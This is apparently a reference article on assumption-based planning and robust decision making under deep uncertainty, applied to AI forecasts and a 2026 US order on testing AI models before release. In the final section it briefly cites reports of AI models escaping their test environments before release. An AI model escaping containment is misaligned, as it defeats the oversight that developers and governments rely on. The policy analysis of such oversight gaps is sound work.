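# Robust decision making and assumption-based planning for AI risks

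## Deep uncertainty and why planning for AI risks faces it

Assumption-based planning (ABP) and robust decision making (RDM) are two methods for choosing a strategy when nobody can give reliable probabilities for what lies ahead. Analysts at the RAND Corporation, a non-profit American research institute, developed both. ABP, which grew out of work for the US Army, identifies the assumptions on which a plan depends and prepares for their failure. RDM uses computer models to test candidate strategies, which may include rules for changing course later, against hundreds or even millions of possible futures. Each future is a complete set of assumptions about how the uncertain factors turn out, and RDM looks for strategies that do tolerably well in most of them. Planners first applied these ideas to armed forces and later to areas such as water supply and energy. Advanced AI is a newer candidate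 because experts disagree about how fast it will improve, what it will do to the world and which policies would make it safer.

### Risk, Knightian uncertainty and deep uncertainty

Most later work starts from a distinction that the economist Frank Knight drew in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). He used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. The difference is whether a group of similar cases exists. An insurer covers thousands of similar houses, and past fires give a fair idea of how many will burn next year. Most business decisions are nearly unique, so the person deciding can rely only on judgment.

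Many questions about AI involve risk in Knight's sense, meaning that the odds can be estimated. Suppose a hospital wants software to look for tumours in chest scans. It can run the software on fifty thousand old scans with known diagnoses and count the misses. If next year's patients resemble those in the old scans, the hospital can use the resulting odds in a budget or an insurance contract.

Later writers usually narrow Knightian uncertainty to cases where the possible outcomes are known but their probabilities are not. In 2025, for example, people could ask whether an AI system would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, by the end of 2027. The answer would be yes or no, but there was no record of similar cases from which to estimate the probability of each.

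*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), the RAND book that set out robust decision making at length, defines deep uncertainty as a situation where analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, any of three things: the models that describe how the driving forces interact, the probabilities of the key variables, and how to value the outcomes. The question of what happens once AI systems can do AI research themselves fits this definition closely. METR (2025), a non-profit group that measures what AI systems can do, found enough disagreement on it to run a pilot survey of eight experts in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with exceptional records at predicting geopolitical events. Some people expect the resulting acceleration to transform the economy, while others doubt that the effect would be so dramatic. They disagree about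 the odds and also about the mechanism, namely whether faster research would lead to still faster research or would soon be held back by something that AI cannot speed up.

Shorter definitions of deep uncertainty, such as the one in RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025), mention actions, consequences and probabilities but leave out values. This omission matters for AI because two officials with identical forecasts can still disagree about how many years of delay to new medicines they would accept in exchange for a smaller chance of disaster.

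Knight himself supplied an objection to treating uncertainty differently from risk. He observed that someone who faces a single decision turns an opinion into a fraction and treats it like any other probability, so the distinction makes no difference to conduct. On this view, a planner should simply act on a best guess. The argument works well for one person with one picture of the world, but much less well for a legislature or several governments, whose members hold different probabilities and different accounts of what a given law would do. Averaging their probabilities produces a number that perhaps none of them believes. Knight also noted that errors of judgment tend to cancel over many decisions, except when a person's whole fortune or life depends on one choice. The worst outcomes that people fear from AI look more like that exception.

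### Predict first, or start from the strategy

The usual way to plan is to predict and then act. Analysts agree on the possible futures and give each future *f* a probability p(f). They then pick the strategy *s* with the highest average value, the sum of p(f) × V(s, f) over all futures, where V(s, f) is the value of the strategy in future *f*. They check how sensitive this choice is to the forecast only after making it.

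Suppose, as an invented example, that a government can spend $10 billion now on testing laboratories, secure data centres and trained staff to prepare for highly capable AI. The preparations would prevent $40 billion of damage if such AI arrives by 2039, and would be useless otherwise. If p is the chance of arrival by 2039, the spending pays for itself on average when 40p is greater than 10, which means when p is above 25%. The dispute over whether to spend the money is then a dispute over p, and a sceptical ministry and an alarmed one could each commission a study that supports the answer it already expected.

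In a set of slides, Lempert lists this kind of gridlock between competing analyses among the problems with predicting first. He adds that analysts underestimate the uncertainties and that a precise-looking forecast can blind decision makers to surprise. He proposes reversing the order, an approach he takes from a 2014 World Bank paper by Nidhi Kalra and colleagues. Analysts start with a proposed strategy, stress-test it to see where it fails, and use what they learn to build a better one.

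In the invented case, the analysts might first test the strategy of waiting, which does badly in futures where capable AI arrives before 2039 and the preparations would have worked. Spending everything at once does badly where the technology comes late or where the laboratories turn out to test for the wrong dangers. Officials who would never agree on p can agree on both of these points. They may then consider a middle course, such as spending $2 billion on whatever takes longest to build and holding back the rest until there is clear warning. The warning may come too late for the remaining work, so the analysts test this strategy too. RDM often scores such failures by regret, the gap between what a strategy achieves in a future and the best that any available strategy would have achieved there. Officials can consider probabilities at the end, when a rough estimate may be enough. If the choice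 changes only at 25%, they don't have to settle whether p is 8% or 17%.

Reversing the order also changes what a computer model is for. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, argues that the quest for predictions can be counter-productive and sometimes dangerous in a fast-changing world, and presents RDM as a way to use computation for better decisions instead of better predictions. A combat simulation, for example, converts assumptions about matters like weather, morale and missile reliability into losses and ground gained. A modeller who is unsure of the assumptions therefore has many answers and no way to choose among them. An analyst who uses RDM does not have to choose, and instead runs the model under a great many sets of assumptions to find the conditions under which a plan fails. Lempert, Popper and Bankes made the same change in their 2003 book when they asked which actions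 today would serve long-term interests instead of what the long-term future will bring.

### How far AI forecasts disagree, and how they have missed

These methods would not be worth the trouble if AI forecasts were good. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide variety of cognitive tasks. The institute used a demanding definition, under which a commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave 2050 as the date and the median superforecaster 2047.

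The respondents gave both dates assuming that the milestone arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Without that assumption, the experts' 25% chance of arrival by 2039 drops to about 20%, and the year by which AGI is more likely than not to have arrived is somewhere between 2050 and 2065.

Leaders of AI laboratories expect it far sooner. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, said in October 2026 that AGI was two to three years away, according to the Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026). His co-founder Shane Legg told the Financial Times in September that he was still comfortable with a 50% chance of "minimal" AGI by 2028, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. By late November, after a run of AI results in mathematics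 and physics, Legg had raised the figure to 65%, the business magazine Inc. Russia reported.

Part of the gap comes from differences in the milestones. Legg's minimal AGI is an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, a much lower bar than beating the top tenth of professionals in every desk occupation. He expects full AGI, which includes feats such as developing new scientific theories, three to six years after minimal AGI, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. Different definitions don't explain Hassabis's forecast, though. He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and he proposes testing whether an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity. That is arguably harder than the panel's milestone, yet his date is about two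 decades earlier.

The government would wait if it used the panel's 20% in its calculation, but would spend the money at once if it used Hassabis's view.

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive also change quickly, and not always in the same direction. Gary Marcus (2026), in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, quoted Hassabis giving five to ten years in January 2026 and "2030 plus or minus a year" a few months later. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the industry, sided with the January forecast and expects no AGI this decade. According to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026), Hassabis has also acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take the technology more seriously, which is a reason not to assume his dates are plain estimates. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines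 2023 2026* (2026) tracks independent forecasters who forecast more than once. They mostly moved their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024 and later during 2025. Everyone who changed a date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier, so a plan based on expert forecasts from late 2025 would have needed a different date by spring.

The forecasts' record of misses is stronger evidence that they are bad than their disagreement is, since one of the disagreeing forecasters might be right. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions, including his own. Superforecasters and the general public were the furthest off, and AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow. Company leaders were the main group that was too optimistic, though only slightly, as what they promised in six months tended to take six to 18. Todd had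 forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion of combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

The largest forecasting miss concerned the Millennium problems. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 published AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open mathematics problem of that rank. Todd put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%. He writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, published a computer-checkable proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium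 problem. Inc. Russia reported that the proof passed a series of independent technical checks within a week, but the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, had not yet recognised the problem as solved.

Todd picked which forecasts to score, and the period is short. Planners also can't correct for forecasting errors just by shifting every date forward. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, predicted that software would displace radiologists within about five years. In 2026 he called that "way early", according to Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026). Scan-reading software did arrive, and he counts about a hundred such systems with federal approval. But he said cheaper readings had led hospitals to do more scans, and that he had based his idea of the job on one former student who only interpreted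 images. Hinton was roughly right about the technology but wrong about how it would affect the work, so better odds on the software's progress would not have fixed his forecast.

A sound model can also produce a poor date. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing power AGI might need and how fast the industry's supply was growing, and arrived at a date in the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits her report with foreseeing that more computing power would drive progress, but judges its date about twenty years too late. That judgment is based on what forecasters now expect, since AGI has not arrived, so it could change.

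### Where ordinary probabilities are enough

Some questions about AI have usable odds, and for those the older way of planning takes less work and gives more precise answers. METR measures the length of software tasks that an AI model can complete with 80% success, based on how long a human expert would need. In May 2026 it estimated 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. A firm that gives the model many similar tasks of about that length can expect roughly one failure in five, and can compare the cost of checking the work with the cost of letting errors through. Simulating thousands of possible futures would add little to that decision.

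Todd and most other forecasters also correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by late 2026. A finance ministry setting a budget one year ahead may need only an ordinary forecast of these, with a margin for error. That forecast would be a much less reliable basis for planning for the 2030s.

Even reliable probability estimates can become outdated, however. A measured failure rate applies only to the model and tasks tested, and models can improve quickly. FrontierMath scores more than doubled in the nine months to September 2026. A firm or regulator that relies on measured rates has to keep measuring them and notice when people start using the system for work that the tests didn't cover.

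## Assumption-based planning in five steps

Assumption-based planning starts from an existing plan, such as a regulator's plan to rely on measured failure rates. Planners list what has to be true for the plan to make sense. The regulator's plan, for example, assumes that next year's AI models will resemble the ones tested. Planners then pick out the assumptions that events could overturn. For each one, they decide what to watch for, whether they can influence the outcome, and what to do now in case the assumption fails anyway.

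The method came out of Army 21, an exercise in which the US Army's Training and Doctrine Command tried to work out how the Army would fight up to 30 years ahead. The command had begun by projecting current trends. In *Army 21 as the U.S. Army's Future Warfighting Concept*, a critical review for RAND, Ben-Horin and Schwarz called projections over 30 to 40 years highly speculative and proposed exploring a range of contrasting visions. James Dewar, a RAND mathematician, and his colleague Morlie Levin began developing another approach in 1987, as Dewar recounts in *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002). Two years later the Berlin Wall fell, and the Army could no longer be sure of even the next few years.

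Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in a RAND report also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, argued that projecting trends is a good basis for planning when the most likely future has roughly an even chance or better of occurring. When no future is nearly that likely, a plan built around the most likely one will probably be wrong. If planners instead prepare for a worst case that combines every known threat and one threat then fades, they can't tell which preparations to change without starting again. Assumption-based planning ties each preparation to a particular assumption, so planners know what to revisit when that assumption grows stronger or weaker.

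### Step 1: identify the assumptions

The first step is to list the assumptions behind a plan. Dewar and colleagues define an assumption as an assertion about some characteristic of the future that underlies an organisation's plans or current operations. They deliberately left out any mention of whether the assertion is true. A planner should treat "The Iraqi army has 3,304 tanks" as an assumption, even though it is phrased as a fact, because the number comes from indirect measurement. Dewar's later definition, in *A taxonomy of assumptions* (2002), replaces "assertion" with "judgment or evaluation" and mentions only plans, not current operations.

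Explicit assumptions are the ones planners have written down. A higher authority may have dictated them, such as that NATO will still exist in 15 years, or the planners may have chosen them, such as that there will be no major nuclear war. Implicit assumptions are not written down, often because nobody has noticed them, but people may also prefer not to mention them. Army planners in 1990 did not write down that there would still be a separate Army in 15 years, although everything they proposed depended on it. Dewar and colleagues recommend examining even these suppressed assumptions from time to time, in private if necessary.

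To find implicit assumptions, planners take a statement of what the organisation will do, such as "We will stress offensive operations", and ask what would have to be true for that to be the right choice. This works best when the statement reflects a real trade-off. A promise to produce the highest-quality soldiers reveals little, because no army would aim for the opposite. The evidence for an implicit assumption is always circumstantial. To show that a plan depends on long-range weapons being effective, an analyst has to point to where the plan relies on them, describe how it would suffer without them, and note that it contains no fallback.

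For Army 21, the RAND team first had to choose a plan to examine. The Army's main field manual dated from 1986 and was due for revision, so the team used the September 1990 draft of AirLand Battle-Future, a concept for fighting about 15 years ahead. They identified about two dozen assumptions in the documents and discussed them with the concept's writers at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas. The two groups agreed on 23 assumptions, 15 explicit and eight implicit. They assumed, for example, that the Army would operate jointly with the other services and that future enemies would more likely come from less developed countries. One implicit assumption was that the United States would have at least rough parity with any enemy in long-range weapons.

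### Step 2: find the load-bearing and vulnerable ones

An assumption is load-bearing if its failure would force a major change in the plan. The 1993 report called such assumptions "important" and identified them in the first step, while Dewar's book called them "load-bearing" and identified them in the second.

The test can give surprising results. The Army's concept assumed that it would fight alongside the forces of other nations, and the Army had spent a great deal of money and effort preparing for this. But the assumption is not load-bearing, because the Army would operate in much the same way if it had to fight alone. The assumption that its long-range weapons would be effective is load-bearing, because the whole concept would be in trouble if they weren't. Dewar and colleagues published nine of the 23 assumptions as examples, and in hindsight they judged that only the implicit ones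 were arguably load-bearing. This small sample supports their view that implicit assumptions are the most worth finding.

A vulnerable assumption is one that a plausible event could overturn within the planning horizon, the latest date that the planners consider. Without a horizon, almost every assumption would count as vulnerable, because almost anything can change eventually. *The essence of Assumption-Based Planning*, the opening chapter of Dewar's 2002 book, illustrates the difference between load-bearing and vulnerable with a dinner for two. The assumption that the other person is free on Friday is load-bearing in every case, but it is very vulnerable for a first date and fairly safe for a spouse's birthday.

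An organisation's leaders often set the planning horizon. If the planners choose it themselves, Dewar and colleagues advise looking only as far ahead as the longest preparation that has to begin today. Suppose one assumption could fail in 25 years and preparing for its failure takes eight. The planners can leave it for later, because preparation doesn't need to start for another 17 years. If another assumption could fail in 20 years and preparation also takes 20, work has to begin now, and the horizon must extend at least 20 years.

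To find vulnerable assumptions, planners collect what Dewar and colleagues call elements of change, which are events or conditions that differ from today, could plausibly occur within the planning horizon, and are relevant to the organisation and its plans. Planners ask what could happen rather than predict what will, and they can draw ideas from any source, including expert opinion, historical parallels, war games and trend projections. They then look for elements that would make an assumption false, and may find several for the same assumption. For example, the Army once assumed that it would keep large forces in Europe. That assumption could have failed because an enemy overran Europe, the Europeans asked the Americans to leave, public opinion at home forced a withdrawal, or the Soviet threat disappeared. Dewar and colleagues note that the last of these happened, although planners would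 not have rated it the most plausible.

The Army 21 team collected its elements of change with a Delphi, a technique that RAND devised for gathering expert opinion without letting one dominant person sway the group. The team asked participants to imagine waking from a 30-year sleep, knowing only that there had been no major nuclear war. Participants had to work out the Army's roles, missions and way of fighting in that future. Before answering, they could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world, none of which could depend on the answer to another.

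The exercise had three rounds. Participants first wrote their ten questions alone. They then saw everyone's questions and wrote ten new ones. Finally, they ranked their questions and explained how each was connected to the Army's way of fighting. The team didn't need the answers, because the questions themselves showed what participants thought might change. An expert who uses one of ten questions to ask whether the United States is still the world's policeman evidently thinks that it might not be. The sleep was meant to stop participants from simply extending the current news, the habit that the team thought had spoiled earlier long-range military planning.

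Sixteen people began the Delphi and 14 finished it. All of them worked at RAND, though almost half were serving officers on assignment there, and the team acknowledged that the group was small and came from one institution. Researchers then used the two lists to discuss which changes would break which assumptions. Dewar and colleagues admit that they had no systematic procedure for this and describe it as a creative process. They selected four pairs to develop into full alternative worlds.

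| Assumption behind the Army's concept | Question that pointed to its failure | Second question, used to give the world its shape |
|---|---|---|
| The Army will keep a primary role in maintaining global stability, from peacetime through to war | Is the United States still the world's policeman, alone or as the main one? | Has the United Nations become cohesive and strong enough to enforce sanctions by military means? |
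| The United States will have at least rough parity in surveillance, long-range weapons and mobility | Does any nation have forces that could threaten the United States or its policies? | Is there a rival military superpower able to destroy the United States? |
| The concept will cover most of what the Army does | Has the Army taken on more missions at home? | Could severe threats to the global environment lead to American intervention? |
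| American long-range weapons will be effective | Have there been breakthroughs in weapons, propulsion or transport? | Are projectile weapons still the main force on the battlefield? |

The examples in the question about a rival superpower were the Soviet Union or Russia, a rearmed Japan and an emergent Brazil. They did not include China, which later dominated American thinking about military rivals. This hardly matters for the method, because the experts had identified an assumption worth worrying about without having to guess correctly which country would overturn it.

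### Step 3: define signposts

In the third step, planners consider how each vulnerable assumption could fail and list signposts to monitor. A signpost is an event or threshold showing that an assumption is failing or weakening. Dewar and colleagues ask that signposts be unambiguous and that they be genuine, meaning not faked to mislead the observer. The Army 21 workshop, a three-day meeting at which military participants developed the four worlds in detail, showed that a signpost can easily meet one of these conditions and not the other.

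In the world where American long-range weapons no longer worked, the participants found signposts quickly. Other countries would have to demonstrate technology that could defeat stealth aircraft or precision-guided weapons, then put it into service, then sell or spread it. Each step leaves visible evidence, and the steps come in a known order. The time between a demonstration and a working system is also fairly well understood, so the first sighting gives a rough timetable for the rest. A country could fake or hide a demonstration, but someone who saw a genuine one would have little doubt about what it meant.

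In the United Nations world, by contrast, the evidence would be genuine, because nobody would have much reason to stage a fake peacekeeping mission, but its meaning would be less clear. If the United Nations stepped into a conflict instead of the United States, that would be some evidence that the Army was losing its role. Dewar and colleagues argue that even intervention in all of the next seven conflicts would not settle the matter. Some conflicts would also be weaker evidence than others. United Nations troops had recently gone to Croatia, but the fighting there was within a country, so the mission was little evidence of who would police disputes between countries. The participants also considered trouble at home that might turn the Army inwards, including a worsening economy, violent unrest and a debate over national service. Despite a concerted effort, they could not find any one event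 that would clearly mark the arrival of this world.

The difference lies in how the two assumptions fail. Weapons become ineffective because someone builds a particular thing, which has to pass through recognisable stages. A country loses the role of world policeman through many separate decisions, with no agreed point at which the role has passed to someone else. For assumptions like the second, Dewar and colleagues advise collecting evidence on both sides and deciding, by judgment, how much of it would amount to a clear indication.

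Clear signposts do sometimes exist for political change. Peter Schwartz, who had run scenario planning at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, described one case in a book that Dewar and colleagues draw on. In the early 1980s Shell was considering a very expensive platform for the Troll gas field off Norway. The project made sense if gas prices stayed high, which depended partly on an informal European agreement to buy no more than 35 percent of its gas from the Soviet Union. Shell's planners wrote a scenario called the "Greening of Russia", in which the Soviet Union reformed its economy, opened up to the West and gained a larger share of the market. They then identified people who might lead such a change, including Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan. In 1985 Gorbachev brought Aganbegyan to Moscow as his chief economic adviser. Few organisations can expect signposts this specific,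 and the account comes from an insider describing a success.

Planners also have to decide who will monitor the plan, since the people who write it are often badly placed to do so. Army doctrine writers, for example, would need intelligence agencies to follow foreign weapons programmes.

### Steps 4 and 5: shaping actions and hedging actions

Shaping actions are meant to influence whether an assumption fails, while hedging actions prepare for its failure. Dewar's example is an unreliable car on the day of the dinner. Taking it to a garage is a shaping action, because it makes a breakdown less likely. Asking a neighbour in advance whether you could borrow theirs is a hedging action, because it lets you get to the restaurant even if your car breaks down.

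Some actions are hard to classify as shaping or hedging. Shell also tested its assumption that oil prices would stay high, and began research on a cleaner, high-performance petrol that it could sell at a premium if oil prices collapsed. Dewar and colleagues call this shaping, because it would keep up the price of Shell's petrol. But the research could not stop oil prices from falling, so it looks more like a hedge against that assumption failing. The label depends on which assumption the planners have in mind, which is a good reason to write the assumption down first.

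To define shaping actions, planners decide whether the failure of an assumption would be good or bad for the organisation, work out how much control they have, and choose actions that use it. This was easy for the Army's long-range weapons. The participants thought the weapons' failure would be bad, and the Army could work to prevent it by concentrating research on ways to defeat possible countermeasures to stealth and precision guidance. Dewar and colleagues concede that this may seem obvious, but say the exercise showed how much of the Army's doctrine depended on that one area of research.

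The Army could do much less about the United Nations world, because it controlled few of the causes. The participants also surprised the researchers by deciding that they preferred this world to the present one. They therefore looked for shaping actions that would help bring it about. The definition allows for this case, in which an organisation wants one of its own assumptions to fail.

Hedging actions take the most work, because they require planners to plan again. Dewar and colleagues recommend describing briefly, but vividly, a world in which the assumption has already failed. The planners then decide how the organisation should respond in that world. The hedging actions are the parts of that response that have to be done today to keep the option open. If rain would drive a picnic indoors, somebody should clear a space in the house beforehand, but carrying in the table can wait until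 it rains. An action can wait only if a signpost would give enough warning.

In the workshop's version of the United Nations world, the organisation calls on the American navy and air force but uses regional armies for fighting on land. The US Army has a small part in overseas operations and a small share of the budget. The participants imagined it doing more at home, including fighting drug trafficking, dealing with civil disorder, policing the border and running national training and education. They redesigned it around a combat force of three to five divisions for use abroad, a large body of reservists for domestic work, and a group of full-time soldiers who would train the National Guard and reserves. Officers would rotate among the three. The participants could then ask what the Army would have to do now to be able to adopt this design later.

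Shell's hedges cost less than a reorganisation. The company made an extra effort to reduce the cost of the Troll platform. It also avoided overinvesting in new fields and, unlike many competitors, did not buy other oil companies at premium prices. When oil prices fell, it bought reserves for half what they had cost six months earlier.

A hedge can also undermine a shaping action. Dewar and colleagues give the example of meeting a wild animal, where the best way to prevent an attack is to stand your ground and look fierce. Backing away to gain a head start is a hedge, but it may provoke the attack. They suggest that an organisation in a similar position may have to hedge in secret, or wait to hedge until the shaping action is clearly failing.

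The method treats assumptions one at a time. M vulnerable assumptions can fail in 2^M − 1 combinations, which is 15 for the four Army 21 assumptions and more than 8 million for all 23. Dewar and colleagues regard planning for all of these as impossible, and tell planners to consider a combination only when there is a clear reason to think its effects need special treatment. A planner who takes assumptions separately would miss how two failures could make each other worse, as they might if the Army lost its advantage in weapons just as it was moving troops to domestic work. Robust decision making has less trouble with this because a computer can run a great many combinations.

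The signposts, shaping actions and hedging actions all depend on the first two steps but not on one another, so planners can do them in any order or stop early. Some organisations may want only the list of vulnerable assumptions. RAND describes even the study in the original report, *Assumption-Based Planning for Army 21*, as a partial implementation.

### The method's limits and Dewar's replies

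Dewar has been open about the weaknesses of his method. He recalls that at a 1995 US Air Force symposium on planning methods, he was the only presenter who discussed his method's weaknesses as well as its strengths.

The method needs a mature plan, because people reveal their assumptions when they have to choose. The RAND team learned this when it tried the method on an early version of the Army's modernisation plan, which ranked everything the Army might want to buy without regard to cost. The list covered almost any future, so the assumptions behind it were too general to be useful. Once the Army had cut the list to fit a budget, the plan was ready for analysis.

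In *Assumption-Based Planning and Force XXI*, Dewar, Isaacson and Leed faced a similar difficulty with the Army's mid-1990s concept for the early 21st century. They observe that a planner who says Russia might become a superpower again reveals little about how likely they think it is until they either do nothing about it or pay for heavy forces and troops in Europe. Because the concept was unfinished, they added a preliminary step. They separated its statements about the world from its statements about what the Army would do, partly by searching for the word "will", which the main document used more than 470 times. Then they tried to connect each action to a reason. An action without one probably rested on an implicit assumption. For example, the Army's call for better ways to avoid killing its own soldiers suggested that telling friend from foe would become harder and that the public would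 tolerate fewer such deaths. If an assumption had no matching action, the Army still had to decide what to do about it. The extra step made the document usable, but some of its assumptions could not be assessed until the Army had made those decisions.

Dewar replies that he kept the method's role narrow on purpose, partly to avoid overselling it. In *Beyond ABP as a post-planning tool*, Dewar (2002) says that it "is not a planning methodology" and is no use for planning from scratch. The method omits the world in which every assumption holds, which planners may consider the most likely one, because he thinks it distracts them from what could go wrong. He adds that planners can use the method during planning as well as afterwards. This will not be enough for some users. Rydmark argues in *Supporting the Assessment of Assumptions in Command and Control*, a paper from the Swedish Defence University,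 that a military staff in the middle of an operation cannot wait for a complete plan before assessing the assumptions.

Planners also cannot know when they have found every assumption. Dewar and colleagues respond that the list grows with each planning cycle, and that spending time on the most important known assumptions matters more than finding them all at once. Dewar adds that showing outsiders the list, described as all the load-bearing assumptions the planners could think of, invites them to add what seems obvious to them. The Force XXI study supports this. The RAND team found 51 explicit and 21 implicit assumptions, and when they asked Army planners what was missing, the planners suggested about three dozen more implicit ones. The researchers had not confirmed that these underlay the concept. Still, the response shows that a careful first search can miss many assumptions, and finding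 one in the next cycle does not help if it has already failed.

Probability also comes back into the method when the list of assumptions is too long. Dewar and colleagues then tell planners to rank assumptions by risk, which is roughly an assumption's importance multiplied by its probability of failing within the planning horizon, and to drop those at the bottom. In an invented example, planners score the upheaval from each failure out of ten. An assumption that scores ten and has a 2% chance of failing gets 0.2, while one that scores three and has a 30% chance gets 0.9. The planners would drop the assumption whose failure would do the most damage because of a guess at a small probability. Dewar and colleagues acknowledge that this can go wrong, and give the disappearance of the Soviet threat in Europe as a change that planners might well have struck off such a list. They advise including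 too much rather than too little, cutting only with the agreement of the organisation's leaders, and postponing some assumptions to a later cycle. This reduces the problem, but somebody still has to decide which assumptions come first.

It is also hard to tell whether the method works. Surprises that never happen can't be observed, and a fair test would need a second, competing plan for the same organisation. Dewar and colleagues propose the more modest standard of whether planners find the method useful, and they judged it a success because parts of the Army had already used it. This is a weak test, because planners might well like a method that has no effect on outcomes.

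Dewar later offered two cases as indirect evidence for the method. In late 2000 his team told the head of planning at a manufacturing company that its plans seemed to assume the economic boom would continue. The planner was taken aback but agreed to consider a downturn. The market fell before the company had finished doing so, and Dewar writes that the company was not entirely prepared but not entirely surprised either. The other case is the assumption of an American lead in long-range weapons, which his team had identified in 1987. The Army changed its doctrine to stress keeping that lead, and the lead later became more secure. In both cases the method revealed an assumption that the planners had missed, but there is no evidence in either that the organisation did better as a result, since the company ran out of time and the Army's assumption never failed.

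There is some independent evidence on what happens when assumptions fail, and it is discouraging. Rydmark cites two earlier studies in which military staffs received information that their plans' assumptions no longer held, but did not change the plans in time. Rydmark thinks the staffs may have missed the failure because they had no adequate technique for assessing their assumptions. One of the studies suggested that identifying crucial assumptions and watching for early signs of trouble can lead to faster replanning, but Rydmark calls this result limited and uncertain and wants controlled experiments to test it.

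## The five steps applied to US testing of AI models before release

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which required federal agencies to set up a voluntary framework for examining the most capable AI models before release. This plan is definite enough for assumption-based planning. The analysis below is this reference's own illustration of the five steps, not an official assessment or a RAND study. It was written in December 2026, with the benefit of hindsight.

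### What the order sets up

Section 3 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and design a framework for working with developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses the benchmark to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can use the framework to ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it, and help choose "trusted partners" that will receive it early.

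The government gets access for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release the model to those partners. Under the order's text, this period ends before public release, though news reports such as Engadget's *Trump signs scaled-back AI cybersecurity order* often say it ends at public release. The partners might be companies that run critical infrastructure, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The order sets no minimum time between their access and public release.

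The idea is to let defenders repair weak software before attackers get the same tools. Section 2 therefore creates a clearinghouse through which government and industry find software flaws and distribute fixes. Under Section 3(c), nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models.

Planners also need a time horizon, but the order has no end date. A later president could revoke it, as Trump revoked Joe Biden's 2023 AI order on his first day back in office. January 2029, when the next president takes office, is a sensible horizon.

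### Five assumptions behind the plan

Some of the assumptions behind the agencies' tasks hardly matter. For example, the order tells the White House budget office to look for grant money for using AI to find software flaws, but model testing can go ahead unchanged if there is none. Five other assumptions matter more.

Because the 30 days count back from a release, the plan makes sense only if a model does little harm while its developer is still using it in-house. This assumption is load-bearing, since a government worried about internal use would need a different plan, one that examined models during training and influenced how companies use them. The assumption is also vulnerable and has arguably already failed. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes cases of models escaping their test environments before release. Officials have since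 moved the review even closer to release. At a White House meeting in August, they encouraged companies to submit models nearly ready for the public instead of early versions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). That helps testers, who want to examine something close to the final product, but it leaves the earlier months unwatched. Axios also reported that employees would have limited access to a model during the review, but did not specify whether these were the government's or the developer's.

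The 30-day limit looks more like the result of bargaining than an estimate of how long testing takes. Engadget reported that an earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14. The Congressional Research Service lists too short a review as one possible gap in the scheme, and notes that the order is unclear about resources for technical work such as the benchmark. The assumption that 30 days is enough is therefore clearly vulnerable, but it is less load-bearing than it seems. If the time proved too short, the plan would need a longer calendar but not a new design, because agencies could keep testing while the trusted partners used the model, provided the developer delayed the public release.

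Trump's order opens by stating that the United States continues to lead the world in AI. The plan assumes that this lead will last, because the framework can only reach developers who want good relations with the US government. It also leaves out open models, which anyone can download and run. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a lobbying firm's AI specialist who said the framework was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen, advanced open models from the Chinese companies Moonshot and Alibaba. If such a model matched the strongest American ones, attackers could have it without any review, and holding back American models would mostly delay the defenders. The assumption is therefore load-bearing. It still holds for now, since the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* credits OpenAI, Anthropic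 and Google DeepMind with a clear lead, but that lead could disappear within two years.

Testing also depends on developers continuing to cooperate, because the order has no penalty for refusing. The assumption that they will is load-bearing and vulnerable. Anthropic and OpenAI have let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test their models before release since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. But developers' relations with the government can worsen, as in March, when the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a term it usually reserves for foreign adversaries. The resulting lawsuit was still under way when the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* appeared.

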